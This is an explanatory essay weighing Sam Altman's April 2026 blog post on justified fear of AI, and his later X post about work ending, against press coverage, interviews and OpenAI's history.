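# Sam Altman's April 2026 blog post on fear of AI, and the evidence for its claims

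## Background: Altman, OpenAI and April 2026

On 10 April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, wrote on his personal blog that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Fortune (2026) reported that he published the post hours after someone threw a firebomb at his house in San Francisco. In the post he asked for calmer rhetoric and a society-wide response to the dangers of AI, and wrote that a few companies should not control the technology. Two shorter texts followed on 26 April: a post on X about the end of work and a signed statement of OpenAI's principles.

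### Altman and OpenAI

Altman, who was 40 that April, is an investor and executive, not a scientist. He was in the first batch of founders at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives start-ups advice and a small amount of money in exchange for shares, in 2005 and was the firm's president from 2014 to 2019, according to The Social Radars, a podcast co-hosted by Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston. People who were there disagree about how he left. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, relying on several of the firm's founders and partners, wrote in the New Yorker that partners' mistrust had pushed him out. Paul Graham, another co-founder, denies this. In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), he recalls that Livingston only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI after he had decided to head OpenAI's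 new for-profit arm. Altman says that nobody fired him.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In May of that year Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan project" for AI, and Musk became a co-founder. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz say Altman told Musk and the researchers he wanted to hire that AI could destroy humanity, so a group with no profit motive and a willingness to slow down for safety ought to build it before Google did. The argument worked well on researchers. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

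OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, it made an unusual promise to stop competing with any other group that came close to building safe AGI first, and to help that group instead.

Research of this kind is expensive, and OpenAI did not keep its main business in the nonprofit. In 2019 Altman set up a "capped-profit" company, owned by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit, and Microsoft invested. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The old nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of it. Musk, who had left long before and founded a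 rival, sued over the move away from the nonprofit and asked for Altman's removal. The case was about to go to trial when Altman wrote his blog post.

OpenAI sells access to its AI models. Most people know it through ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more, which lets it answer questions, draft letters or hold a conversation. The company also offers Codex, a tool that writes software. Businesses pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products, increasingly as "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In early 2026 OpenAI took on work for the Pentagon that its rival Anthropic had lost after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

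In April 2026, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* put OpenAI's last reported revenue at an annual rate of $25 billion, against $30 billion for Anthropic, with the caution that the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion from investors, in what Marantz called the biggest fundraising round in history. As far as he and Farrow could tell, it was still losing money. Much of its spending goes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. According to Marantz, one that OpenAI is building in the United Arab Emirates will cover seven times the area of Central Park and use about as much electricity as Miami.

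Altman has lost his position at OpenAI once. In November 2023 the board, which then answered to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors, fired him, saying he was "not consistently candid". He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. One of them, Helen Toner, explained her reasons on a podcast the following spring. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said the directors had not known in advance about ChatGPT's release and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". An outside inquiry into the affair produced no written report.

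### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

According to Marantz, ChatGPT can help someone write an email, while an AGI could also discover a drug or make new discoveries in physics. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people who look at the same systems disagree about how near it is, or whether it has arrived. In April 2026 an OpenAI executive held the title of chief executive for AGI deployment. The commentary in Daring Fireball likened this to being "CEO of ghost busting", on the grounds that AGI did not yet exist by any reasonable definition.

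Superintelligence goes further, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Its definition also varies by source. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described it as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, and said it did not yet exist. OpenAI's definition, in the policy paper the article covered, is stricter in one respect because it requires systems to outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI". A system that beats an unaided expert would not qualify if the same expert could beat it with a chatbot's help.

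Frontier models, by contrast, exist at any given time, because the term means the most capable AI models of that time. A model loses the label as better ones appear. The companies that build them are often called frontier laboratories, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Arguments about Altman also use two terms from safety research. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The worry that drew many of OpenAI's first researchers was that a failure of alignment could be an existential risk, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

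### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz spent about a year and a half on "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", an article of some 16,000 words. They interviewed more than 100 people with connections to Altman, spoke to him repeatedly, and obtained internal documents, chiefly memos that Sutskever compiled before Altman's firing in 2023 and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former head of safety at OpenAI who left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Tech Brew reported that one memo begins with a list of Altman's habits, the first of which is "Lying"; Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Many of the incidents are small, such as offering the same job to two people. The more serious ones concern safety, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes several of them at length. According to Amodei's notes, Altman denied in 2019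 that the Microsoft contract contained a clause that undercut the charter's promise to help a rival, until Amodei read the clause aloud. Altman also allegedly failed to tell the board that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that would study how to control superintelligence; four people who worked on or closely with the team said the actual share was one to two per cent, and the company dissolved the team a year later. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember the exchange about the contract, and he disputed other accounts. He attributed some of his troubles to a dislike of conflict and said he had adapted as circumstances changed. On safety, he said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and in a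 later statement he agreed that running an AI company demands "a heightened level of integrity". An OpenAI researcher who writes as roon replied to the article that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes. The article also includes colleagues' defences of Altman, and Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* noted that it reaches no definitive verdict. The reporters say the documents show a pattern of behaviour but contain no smoking gun, and Farrow said afterwards that he did not see Altman as a villain.

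### The events of April 2026

At about 12:45 a.m. on Monday 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, but neither was hurt, according to the Associated Press's *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026).

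Later that day, 6 April, OpenAI released a 13-page paper on economic policy, with ideas that included a public wealth fund. The paper's web page, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), is now dated 9 June because OpenAI updated it then. The New Yorker investigation also came out on 6 April, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered both that evening.

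On Tuesday 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that is notably good at finding security flaws in software. It also announced Project Glasswing, its joint effort with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies to secure the world's most critical software (Anthropic, 2026).

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house before dawn on Friday 10 April, at 3:45 a.m. by his account. It bounced off the house and hurt nobody. Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026) write in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* that about an hour later police answered a report of a man threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and arrested a 20-year-old there.

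Altman published his blog post that afternoon, 10 April, with a photograph of his husband and their child. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* says it appeared on "Friday afternoon", and Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) had quoted it by 12 April. Some accounts wrongly place the post in late April, with his other two texts.

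Early on Sunday 12 April, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards the house. Police arrested two people later that day, Information Age reported. OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer.

On Sunday 26 April, Altman wrote his X post about the end of work. The same day, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, he pledged to resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few". The next day, Euronews (2026) compared the new text with the 2018 charter. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the five principles at the start of its public policy agenda.

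## What the blog post says

### The photograph and the "incendiary" article

Altman's post of 10 April 2026 opens with a photo of his husband, Oliver Mulherin, and their child. "Here is a photo of my family," he wrote, as quoted by Business Today. "I love them more than anything." The couple normally keep their family life private, but Altman wrote "Images have power, I hope", and thought the photo "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house", whatever that person thought of him.

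The post soon reached Hacker News, Y Combinator's forum for programmers. In a copy of the discussion on the site frontpage, one reader asked whether photographs of the millions of other families Altman's work might affect had no power. Another replied that people can hate the head of a powerful company and still need reminding that a fire at his house could kill his husband and child. The second reader also thought the photograph was a fair response to the New Yorker's artwork, which showed Altman choosing between faces.

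"Words have power too," Altman wrote, referring to "an incendiary article about me a few days ago", plainly the New Yorker investigation. Someone had told him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him, but he had brushed this aside. Now he was "awake in the middle of the night and pissed", and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". The tone is unusual for Altman, whose public image, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*, had long depended on "sounding like a calm adult around squabbling children".

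In this passage Altman did not directly claim that the article caused the attack. The court records are better evidence on that question. He repeated another person's warning and regretted ignoring it. Still, "incendiary" is a pointed word in a post about a firebomb, and The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* interpreted him as believing the two events were connected. He later withdrew the word on X, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day". The Decoder also noted that many of the article's most critical details came from Altman himself, in conversations with the reporters.

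### Altman's beliefs about AI

Altman then wrote that he feels morally obliged to work towards prosperity for everyone, empower people and advance science and technology. He predicted that AI "will be the most powerful tool for expanding human capability and potential" yet seen. This compares AI only with other tools that extend what people can do, not with technologies such as the hydrogen bomb. He also predicted that demand for AI would be "essentially uncapped" and wrote that the world "deserves huge amounts of AI". OpenAI sells AI, so he has a large commercial interest in both statements.

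The tone then changes. "It will not all go well," Altman wrote, adding that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society is going through "the largest change to society in a long time, and perhaps ever". He argued that getting safety right would take more than aligned models. "We urgently need a society-wide response to be resilient to new threats", he wrote, including policy to help people through "a difficult economic transition". He also wrote that AI "has to be democratized; power cannot be too concentrated". He expected some current beliefs to turn out wrong, so "sometimes we will need to change our mind quickly", a line that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted. "No one understands the impacts of superintelligence yet," he wrote, "but they will be immense."

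One Hacker News reader found it disingenuous for Altman to ask for huge amounts of AI and then concede that things will go wrong. The reader argued that if Altman cared about the harm, he would stop. That argument assumes that stopping would prevent the harm. Someone who expects other companies to build the same systems anyway can sincerely fear them and still keep building them. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google. Later in the post, though, Altman gives grounds for distrusting this reasoning.

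### Fact, forecast and value

Five of the post's claims can be set against evidence, though different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of AI is justified | Value judgement resting on facts and forecasts | Harm so far, estimates of harm to come, and what frightened people and governments do |
| The change is the largest in a long time, perhaps ever | Part fact, part forecast | Jobs, output and daily life today, compared with industrialisation or electrification |
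| Safety needs a society-wide response as well as aligned models | Forecast about threats, plus a value judgement about who should act | Cases in which a model worked as intended and people still came to harm |
| Power must not be too concentrated | Value judgement | Market shares, computing power, and who can overrule the companies |
| The democratic process must stay stronger than companies | Value judgement with a factual assumption inside it | Whether legislatures pass and enforce rules that the companies oppose |

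The claim about the size of the change is the closest to a statement of fact, because Altman wrote that we are "in the process of witnessing" it. Statistics can measure what has already happened, but they can't define "largest". A technology that altered most office jobs within ten years would bring change faster than the industrial revolution did, but it might change the way people live much less. Altman also commits himself to very little by writing "perhaps ever", since hardly any finding could refute it.

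Altman's claim that safety requires a society-wide response depends on the limits of alignment. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, even if they intend harm. OpenAI's precautions with its own models also don't make other developers' models safe. Nor does alignment prevent economic harm, since a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot loses work because the chatbot does its job. Altman's response therefore needs both of its parts, defences against new threats and help through economic change. A Hacker News reader who agreed with him put the chance of the United States managing this soon at close to zero.

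Evidence can show how much power a few companies hold but not how much is "too" much, so people who agree on every market figure may still disagree about that.

Altman wrote, "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies." The word "remains" implies that it is more powerful now. He added that OpenAI would have to work within that process even when it was "messy and slower than we'd like". Platformer endorsed the principle wholeheartedly but doubted the company's commitment to it, citing OpenAI's lobbying against AI rules in California and the European Union, though it conceded that lobbying is, to some extent, a way of working within the democratic process. OpenAI's *AI policy window* has since announced the company's support for four California AI bills.

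### What "justified" can mean

A fear can be justified in at least three senses. The feared thing may be real or possible. The fear may be proportionate to how likely and how bad that thing is. Or acting on the fear may make people safer.

Someone who is terrified of flying fears something real, because aeroplanes do crash, but the terror is far out of proportion to the risk. A fear can also be justified and still prompt the wrong response. A swimmer caught in a rip current has every reason to be afraid, but the obvious response, swimming straight for the beach against the current, is how people become exhausted and drown.

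Altman's text most supports the first sense, since the size of the change and his admission that some of it will go badly are reasons to think there is something real to be afraid of. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he named two specific risks, losing control of alignment and a dangerous concentration of power. The same month, he repeated at the Dreamforce technology conference that the world is "right to be afraid" (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

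Whether the fear is proportionate is harder to judge. If no one understands the impacts of superintelligence, no one, including Altman, can say precisely how much fear is enough. An immense and poorly understood danger may deserve a lot of fear even if the worst outcome is unlikely, but judging how much still requires a rough idea of how unlikely that outcome is, and Altman's word "immense" doesn't provide one. Altman had once described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Platformer asked whether, if he was right, people shouldn't at some point "(non-violently) freak out". On this view, alarm is the proportionate response, and it is unclear what calming down would involve.

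The best reply draws on the third sense. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, written after the attack, the blogger thezvi condemns violence as both immoral and ineffective, despite thinking that AI will probably kill everyone. Several people online called this combination incoherent, arguing that anyone who truly expected AI executives to cause human extinction would think killing them justified. thezvi quotes an answer from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Higher stakes make it more valuable to avert the disaster, but they add no merit to an act that would not avert it, and they do not cancel the moral objection to murder. Someone can therefore think a fear is fully proportionate and still reject what a frightened person does about it.

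Altman has made a political version of this argument. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reported that in August he told the podcaster David Senra he worried about AI escaping human control, but also that fear of this could help put a few companies or people in control. A frightened public might, for example, hand the technology to whichever small group promised to keep it safe. This is a real possibility, but also a convenient one for a company facing regulation. It counts only against responses that concentrate power. Outside inspection of every frontier laboratory, for instance, would respond to the fear without giving any one laboratory control. thezvi's post quotes Michael Vassar complaining about the false choice between ignoring a danger and "crisis, panic, centralize power and remove accountability".

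### His account of his own failings

After discussing AI, Altman described himself as "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". Thinking about the coming trial, he was proud that he had firmly refused Musk "the unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI", which he believed had helped OpenAI survive. This is one litigant's account of an old negotiation, published shortly before the trial. He was also proud that OpenAI had, against the odds, built powerful AI, raised the money for its infrastructure and delivered its services at scale. He wrote that many companies say they will change the world and that OpenAI had done so.

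Altman wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which had caused "great pain for me and OpenAI", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to "a huge mess for the company". In an earlier post, *Reflections*, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #10*, he wrote that the board fired him "by surprise on a video call" while he was in a Las Vegas hotel room, and published its announcement right after hanging up.

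In the 2026 passage, Altman discussed his own conduct but did not mention the board's charge that he was not candid. He admitted to disliking conflict and handling a quarrel badly, but neither is an admission of dishonesty. He apologised to "people I've hurt" without naming them. He also wrote that OpenAI was now a major platform, not a start-up, and had to "operate in a more predictable way".

Some Hacker News readers thought the humility was a performance. One argued that the attack had given Altman a chance to look human when distrust of him was one of OpenAI's biggest problems. That is a guess about his motive, and the post would probably read much the same even if the guess were wrong.

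### The ring of power

Altman next tried to explain why there had been "so much Shakespearean drama between the companies in our field". He wrote, "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it." He said AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things". The reference is to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring gives its owner power to dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who handles it, including people who mean to use it for good. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his qualification that the ring stands for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

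The reasoning behind this is easy to fill in. Suppose a researcher becomes convinced that AGI is possible and that whoever controls it will have enormous power. The researcher trusts none of the other candidates and concludes that the safest course is to get there first. The others distrust the researcher and conclude the same. They may all mean well, but they will still race, fall out, sue each other and excuse things they would normally refuse to do, because little else seems important compared with control of the future. Looking for a more virtuous owner doesn't help, since each of them already believes they are that owner. OpenAI's own history fits this pattern rather well, from its founders' wish to beat Google to the feud with Musk.

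Others had used the metaphor against Altman before he used it. At the TED conference in 2025, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, showed a picture of the ring and raised Musk's charge that it had corrupted Altman. Altman asked for examples. *OpenAI #13* listed eight, beginning with OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. In the blog post, Altman extends the ring's influence to the whole field, which explains the industry's feuds better and is also gentler about his own part in them.

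The only solution Altman could think of was "sharing the technology with people broadly", and "for no one to have the ring". He saw "individual empowerment" and keeping the democratic system in control as the two obvious ways to do this. In Tolkien's story the heroes destroy the ring, and sharing it would have been a disaster. Altman's version makes sense only because his ring stands for the ambition of sole control, which he wants people to give up while the technology itself spreads.

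MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports that Altman acknowledged a downside of sharing control of AI at a summit in India in February. He said that "some things are going to go wrong" if control is shared, and that this has to be accepted to avoid having "one thing go mega wrong". This trade-off is good if the worst outcome is a dictator or a monopoly, but much worse if it is a failure of alignment, because a single misaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster, and each additional builder is another chance to produce one.

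The two dangers Altman named in September therefore call for different remedies, and the ring argument deals with only one of them. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman asked for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Somebody would have to set and enforce those limits, and whoever did would hold a good deal of power over AGI.

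Sharing access to AI is also different from sharing control of it. Anyone can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides which model they get, what it will refuse to do and when to withdraw it. One Hacker News reader said that the line about democratization rang "incredibly hollow" from a company that had abandoned its open-source roots. Even giving a model away can help a company stay dominant. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, made public in Musk's lawsuit and reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman wanted to release a model before a competitor did. He expected the release to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and to leave newcomers less able to find funding. The email shows him treating openness as a way to keep competitors out, though it cannot establish what he wanted in 2026.

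PC Gamer raised the most direct objection, asking why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder in AGI at all if the goal is to democratise it. Altman had written that OpenAI wants "to be a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". This addresses the suspicion that he wants a monopoly, but not the worry that three or four companies will hold nearly all of the power between them, since each could truthfully say that it did not have all of it. In his principles of 26 April, he sets a stricter standard by rejecting a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold the power, since OpenAI would obviously be one of them.

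Hacker News readers argued over whether such statements do any good if Altman doesn't mean them. One thought they do, because a chief executive who disclaims power makes it easier for everyone else to limit it. Another thought they make it harder, because people see less need for checks on a man who says he doesn't want power. The ring argument supports the second reader's caution. If wanting to control AGI distorts the judgement of well-meaning people, Altman's assurance that he does not want all the power is weak protection. Protection then has to come from the other half of his remedy, legislatures and courts that can overrule OpenAI.

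### The closing plea

Altman ended by sympathising with anti-technology feeling and welcoming "good-faith criticism and debate". He wrote that people should meanwhile "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Altman did not specify whose rhetoric he meant. Because the request followed the passage on the "incendiary" article, it could easily sound as if he were addressing journalists and critics. The Decoder read it as addressed to the AI industry, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds over military work, and the word "figuratively" fits that reading. Either way, Platformer objected that AI executives had themselves spent a decade describing the technology as a threat to human existence, and that Altman was now asking for calm from people who had begun to believe them.

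The same column also reported a memo to OpenAI staff in which Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, wrote that Anthropic relied on fear and restriction, and on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Altman had presented the worry about concentrated power as a reason for everyone in the field to step back, but Dresser used it as a selling point against a competitor. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, responded that its leaders "should stop caricaturing Anthropic", because this encourages tribalism when the companies urgently need to cooperate on safety.

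## The X post about work ending and the economy collapsing

Sixteen days after the blog post, at 15:37 UTC on Sunday 26 April, Altman (2026) posted two lines on X, each in its own quotation marks, with no other text and no speakers named. The first speaker predicts that "post-AGI, no one is going to work" and that "the economy is going to collapse". The second is "switching to polyphasic sleep" because they find GPT-5.5 in Codex so useful that they "can't afford to be sleeping for such long stretches" and missing out on work. A copy of the post made about eight hours later shows 706,000 views.

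Polyphasic sleep means sleeping several times in 24 hours instead of once. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model. The company had released it to paying subscribers on 23 April, three days before the post, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Altman Warns AGI Could Collapse the Economy* (2026). The day before Altman's post, Willison (2026) quoted Romain Huet of OpenAI explaining that the company had merged its coding models with its main model. "GPT-5.5 in codex" is therefore the ordinary model, used through OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

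### How outlets reported it

Many outlets presented the first line as Altman's own prediction. ProPakistani wrote that he had "shared a bold view" of the future and connected it to his "long-running belief" that AGI could transform society. AI Coachella Valley called the line a warning, misdated it to 25 April, and linked it to the economic policy paper OpenAI released on 6 April.

Punctuation probably caused some of this confusion. Reporters put quotation marks around any line they quote, so Altman's own marks disappear. A report that Altman wrote "no one is going to work" looks the same whether he was making the claim or quoting someone who makes it. ProPakistani also reproduced the whole post with its original marks, so a careful reader of that article could have noticed the difference.

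A Times of India story gives both interpretations. The copy in Wombatech's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is literally losing sleep over the technology* begins by reporting that Altman "predicted economic collapse", but later describes the lines as "deliberately contradictory", with the first "echoing the popular doomer fear" that AGI will make human work obsolete. ("Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.) These descriptions don't fit together well, because if Altman was echoing other people's fear in order to contradict it, he was not predicting a collapse.

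Coverage of the second line had similar problems. Telecomlive's *'I can't afford to sleep'* took it as Altman's real plan to change his sleep, and as advertising for Codex. MindStudio's *Sam Altman's Most Honest Tweet*, a blog post by a company that sells software for building AI agents, correctly described the post as two quotations side by side, but still concluded that Altman was changing his own sleep schedule. Its introduction also attributes to Altman a commenter's remark that the line about sleep was the most honest thing he had ever said. The commenter, Cheyen Jiao, thought the line showed how valuable Altman found each hour with the tool. Altman marked both lines in the same way, so readers need some other reason to treat the first as someone else's words and the second as his own confession.

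Altman's earlier posts about work had already drawn criticism. In February he wrote that using Codex had left him feeling useless and sad. Fortune (2026) reported that some people accused him of crying "into a giant pile of money", and that a food writer described watching her career "disappear" while AI produced "hollow copies" of her work. In March he thanked the people who had written complex software "character-by-character", before AI could do it for them. Futurism's *Thanks, You're Fired* called this "tone-deaf and borderline vindictive". People who had read those posts might well believe he would announce the end of everyone's job and then boast about his new product.

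### A forecast or two voices

On the first reading, Altman is predicting that AGI will end work and wreck the economy, and he is also losing sleep over Codex. On the second, he is quoting or inventing two speakers, and the second speaker makes the first look foolish. Jokes on X often put two unattributed quotations together and leave readers to notice the clash.

The quotation marks are the most direct evidence for the second reading. People don't normally put their own predictions in quotation marks, and Altman had no need to mark a change of speaker if both lines were his. The marks aren't conclusive, since people also quote things they agree with. But anyone who attributes the first line to Altman needs to show that he endorsed it, and he did not do so in the post.

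The contrast between the two lines supports the same reading. The first speaker expects better AI to leave people with nothing to do, while the second, who has just been given better AI, has so much to do that they resent the hours lost to sleep. One explanation, from MindStudio, is that organisations always have more projects they want to pursue than people to work on them, so a tool that speeds up the work lets them take on more.

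The joke's second line makes the first sound silly, but it is a weak argument against it. GPT-5.5 could make a programmer busier in 2026 even if a much more capable system later left that programmer with no job. Someone who expected work to end soon might also work harder now, while it still paid.

The timing also suggests that Altman was joking. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on the Thursday before his Sunday post, so he had an obvious reason to joke about how hard it was to stop using it. It would have been strange to promote the model and predict in the same post that this line of technology would ruin the economy. Such a prediction would also have clashed with the statement of principles he published that day, which names universal prosperity as one of OpenAI's aims. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Altman has often said alarming things about the technology he sells.

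He was also in a joking mood. *AFK Night Shifts, ClawSweeper Aftermath & Codex on a Tamagotchi* (2026), a digest of programmers' posts from that weekend, quotes him comparing OpenAI with its competitors: "we still get looksmaxxed on frontend a little but we IQmog hard now". In internet slang, this roughly means that rivals' models still design better-looking web pages but OpenAI's is much smarter. A developer who shared the remark added, "take the alcohol away from him".

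### What Altman had said about work before the post

Altman had made large predictions about jobs, and *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen* (Schneid, 2026) collects several of them. He had said that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today" and that whole categories would be "totally, totally gone". But he had also said that the people affected would "find all sorts of new things to do". Losing most of today's jobs is different from having no work at all; most of the jobs people did two centuries ago are also gone, and people still work.

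He repeated this combination in the months before the post. *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* (Hiner) excerpts a December 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in which Altman said "I am not a jobs doomer" and advised against betting against "evolutionary biology". He presumably meant that people's drives to be useful and to compete would outlast any particular job. He spelled this out at a summit in New Delhi in February. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that "current jobs are going to get disrupted" and that it will be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models. He also said that a superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than he could. Yet he was confident that people would keep wanting to be useful to each other, create things and gain status, and said "we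 always find new and better things to do".

At the same summit, he told CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", in which employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, as well as "some real displacement", Fortune (2026) reported. He did not know how much there was of each.

Altman was at his gloomiest on 11 March, at an infrastructure conference held in Washington by the investment firm BlackRock. According to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he said that capitalism had depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that this changes if people in many current jobs cannot outwork a GPU. The reasoning is that workers can bargain over pay because business owners need them. If chips can do the same work for less, owners need workers less and can keep more of the income. Asked whether society was thinking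 about such problems in the right way, he said it was starting to, but that if there were an easy answer, someone would already have found it, "so I don't think anyone knows what to do".

Shortly before that, in reply to another question, Altman had come closest to predicting something like an economic collapse. He could imagine a boom in which quality of life kept improving while GDP, the standard measure of an economy's output, "in the way we currently measure it, goes down and down". He compared this to a very long period of deflation, or falling prices. An economist looking only at the official figures might call this a collapse, but Altman was describing people becoming better off in ways the figures don't show, which is almost the opposite of what the first speaker in the X post means.

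Altman finished by saying "I'm not a long-term jobs doomer", though he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, dated the line about doomers to December. Altman did use a shorter version in December, but he also said the line on stage in March, about a minute after admitting that nobody knew what to do.

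Altman made these remarks before the X post, so he can't have been trying to repair any damage it did. They are hard to reconcile with reading the post as a forecast. That reading would mean he had given up a view he had held publicly since at least December and announced the change in a single line in quotation marks.

### What he said afterwards

Altman seems never to have explained the post. He came closest about a week later, in another post on X, which LatestLY's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans* covered on 3 May. As quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not "entities to replace them", and that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong". He also imagined that people who did not want to work hard could still live very well. Neither outlet connected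 this with the post of 26 April, but the later post shows Altman himself rejecting the first speaker's view within days.

He went further on 26 May, when he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). One reason was that he had let an AI answer his messages under the label "Sam's AI" and found that people, himself included, cared about dealing with a person, so he went back to answering some himself. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", but said the danger "still may" arrive. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he also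 said some kinds of work, such as customer support, would largely disappear.

Altman's 1 June interview with CNBC (2026) bears most directly on the X post. When David Faber asked about the public backlash against AI, Altman imitated "people in A.I." who say "there's going to be no jobs" and offer everyone a basic income instead. "I think that's a terrible message," he said. The message he imitated is close to the first line of the post, which he also attributed to other people. He still thought people were "right to be anxious", and when Faber asked what had made him more hopeful about jobs, he began with "I'm not sure". As evidence, he said that the companies he knew that used AI most were also hiring most, while those blaming AI for layoffs generally used it least. This is an impression from someone who sells AI to companies, so employment statistics are better evidence.

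In July he made the second speaker's point himself, telling the podcast *Relentless* that superintelligence would leave everyone "much busier than we thought", and that people would complain about this but "secretly" be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…*, considered this an insult from someone who had helped to damage the job market.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Schneid that Americans dislike AI and that the industry had responded with "an about-face" on jobs. He found it hard to tell whether its leaders had changed their forecasts or were "just trying to change the narrative". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public that spring. Altman therefore had good reasons to sound cheerful in May and June whatever he believed, so his remarks from those months are weaker evidence of his views than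 the ones from before the post.

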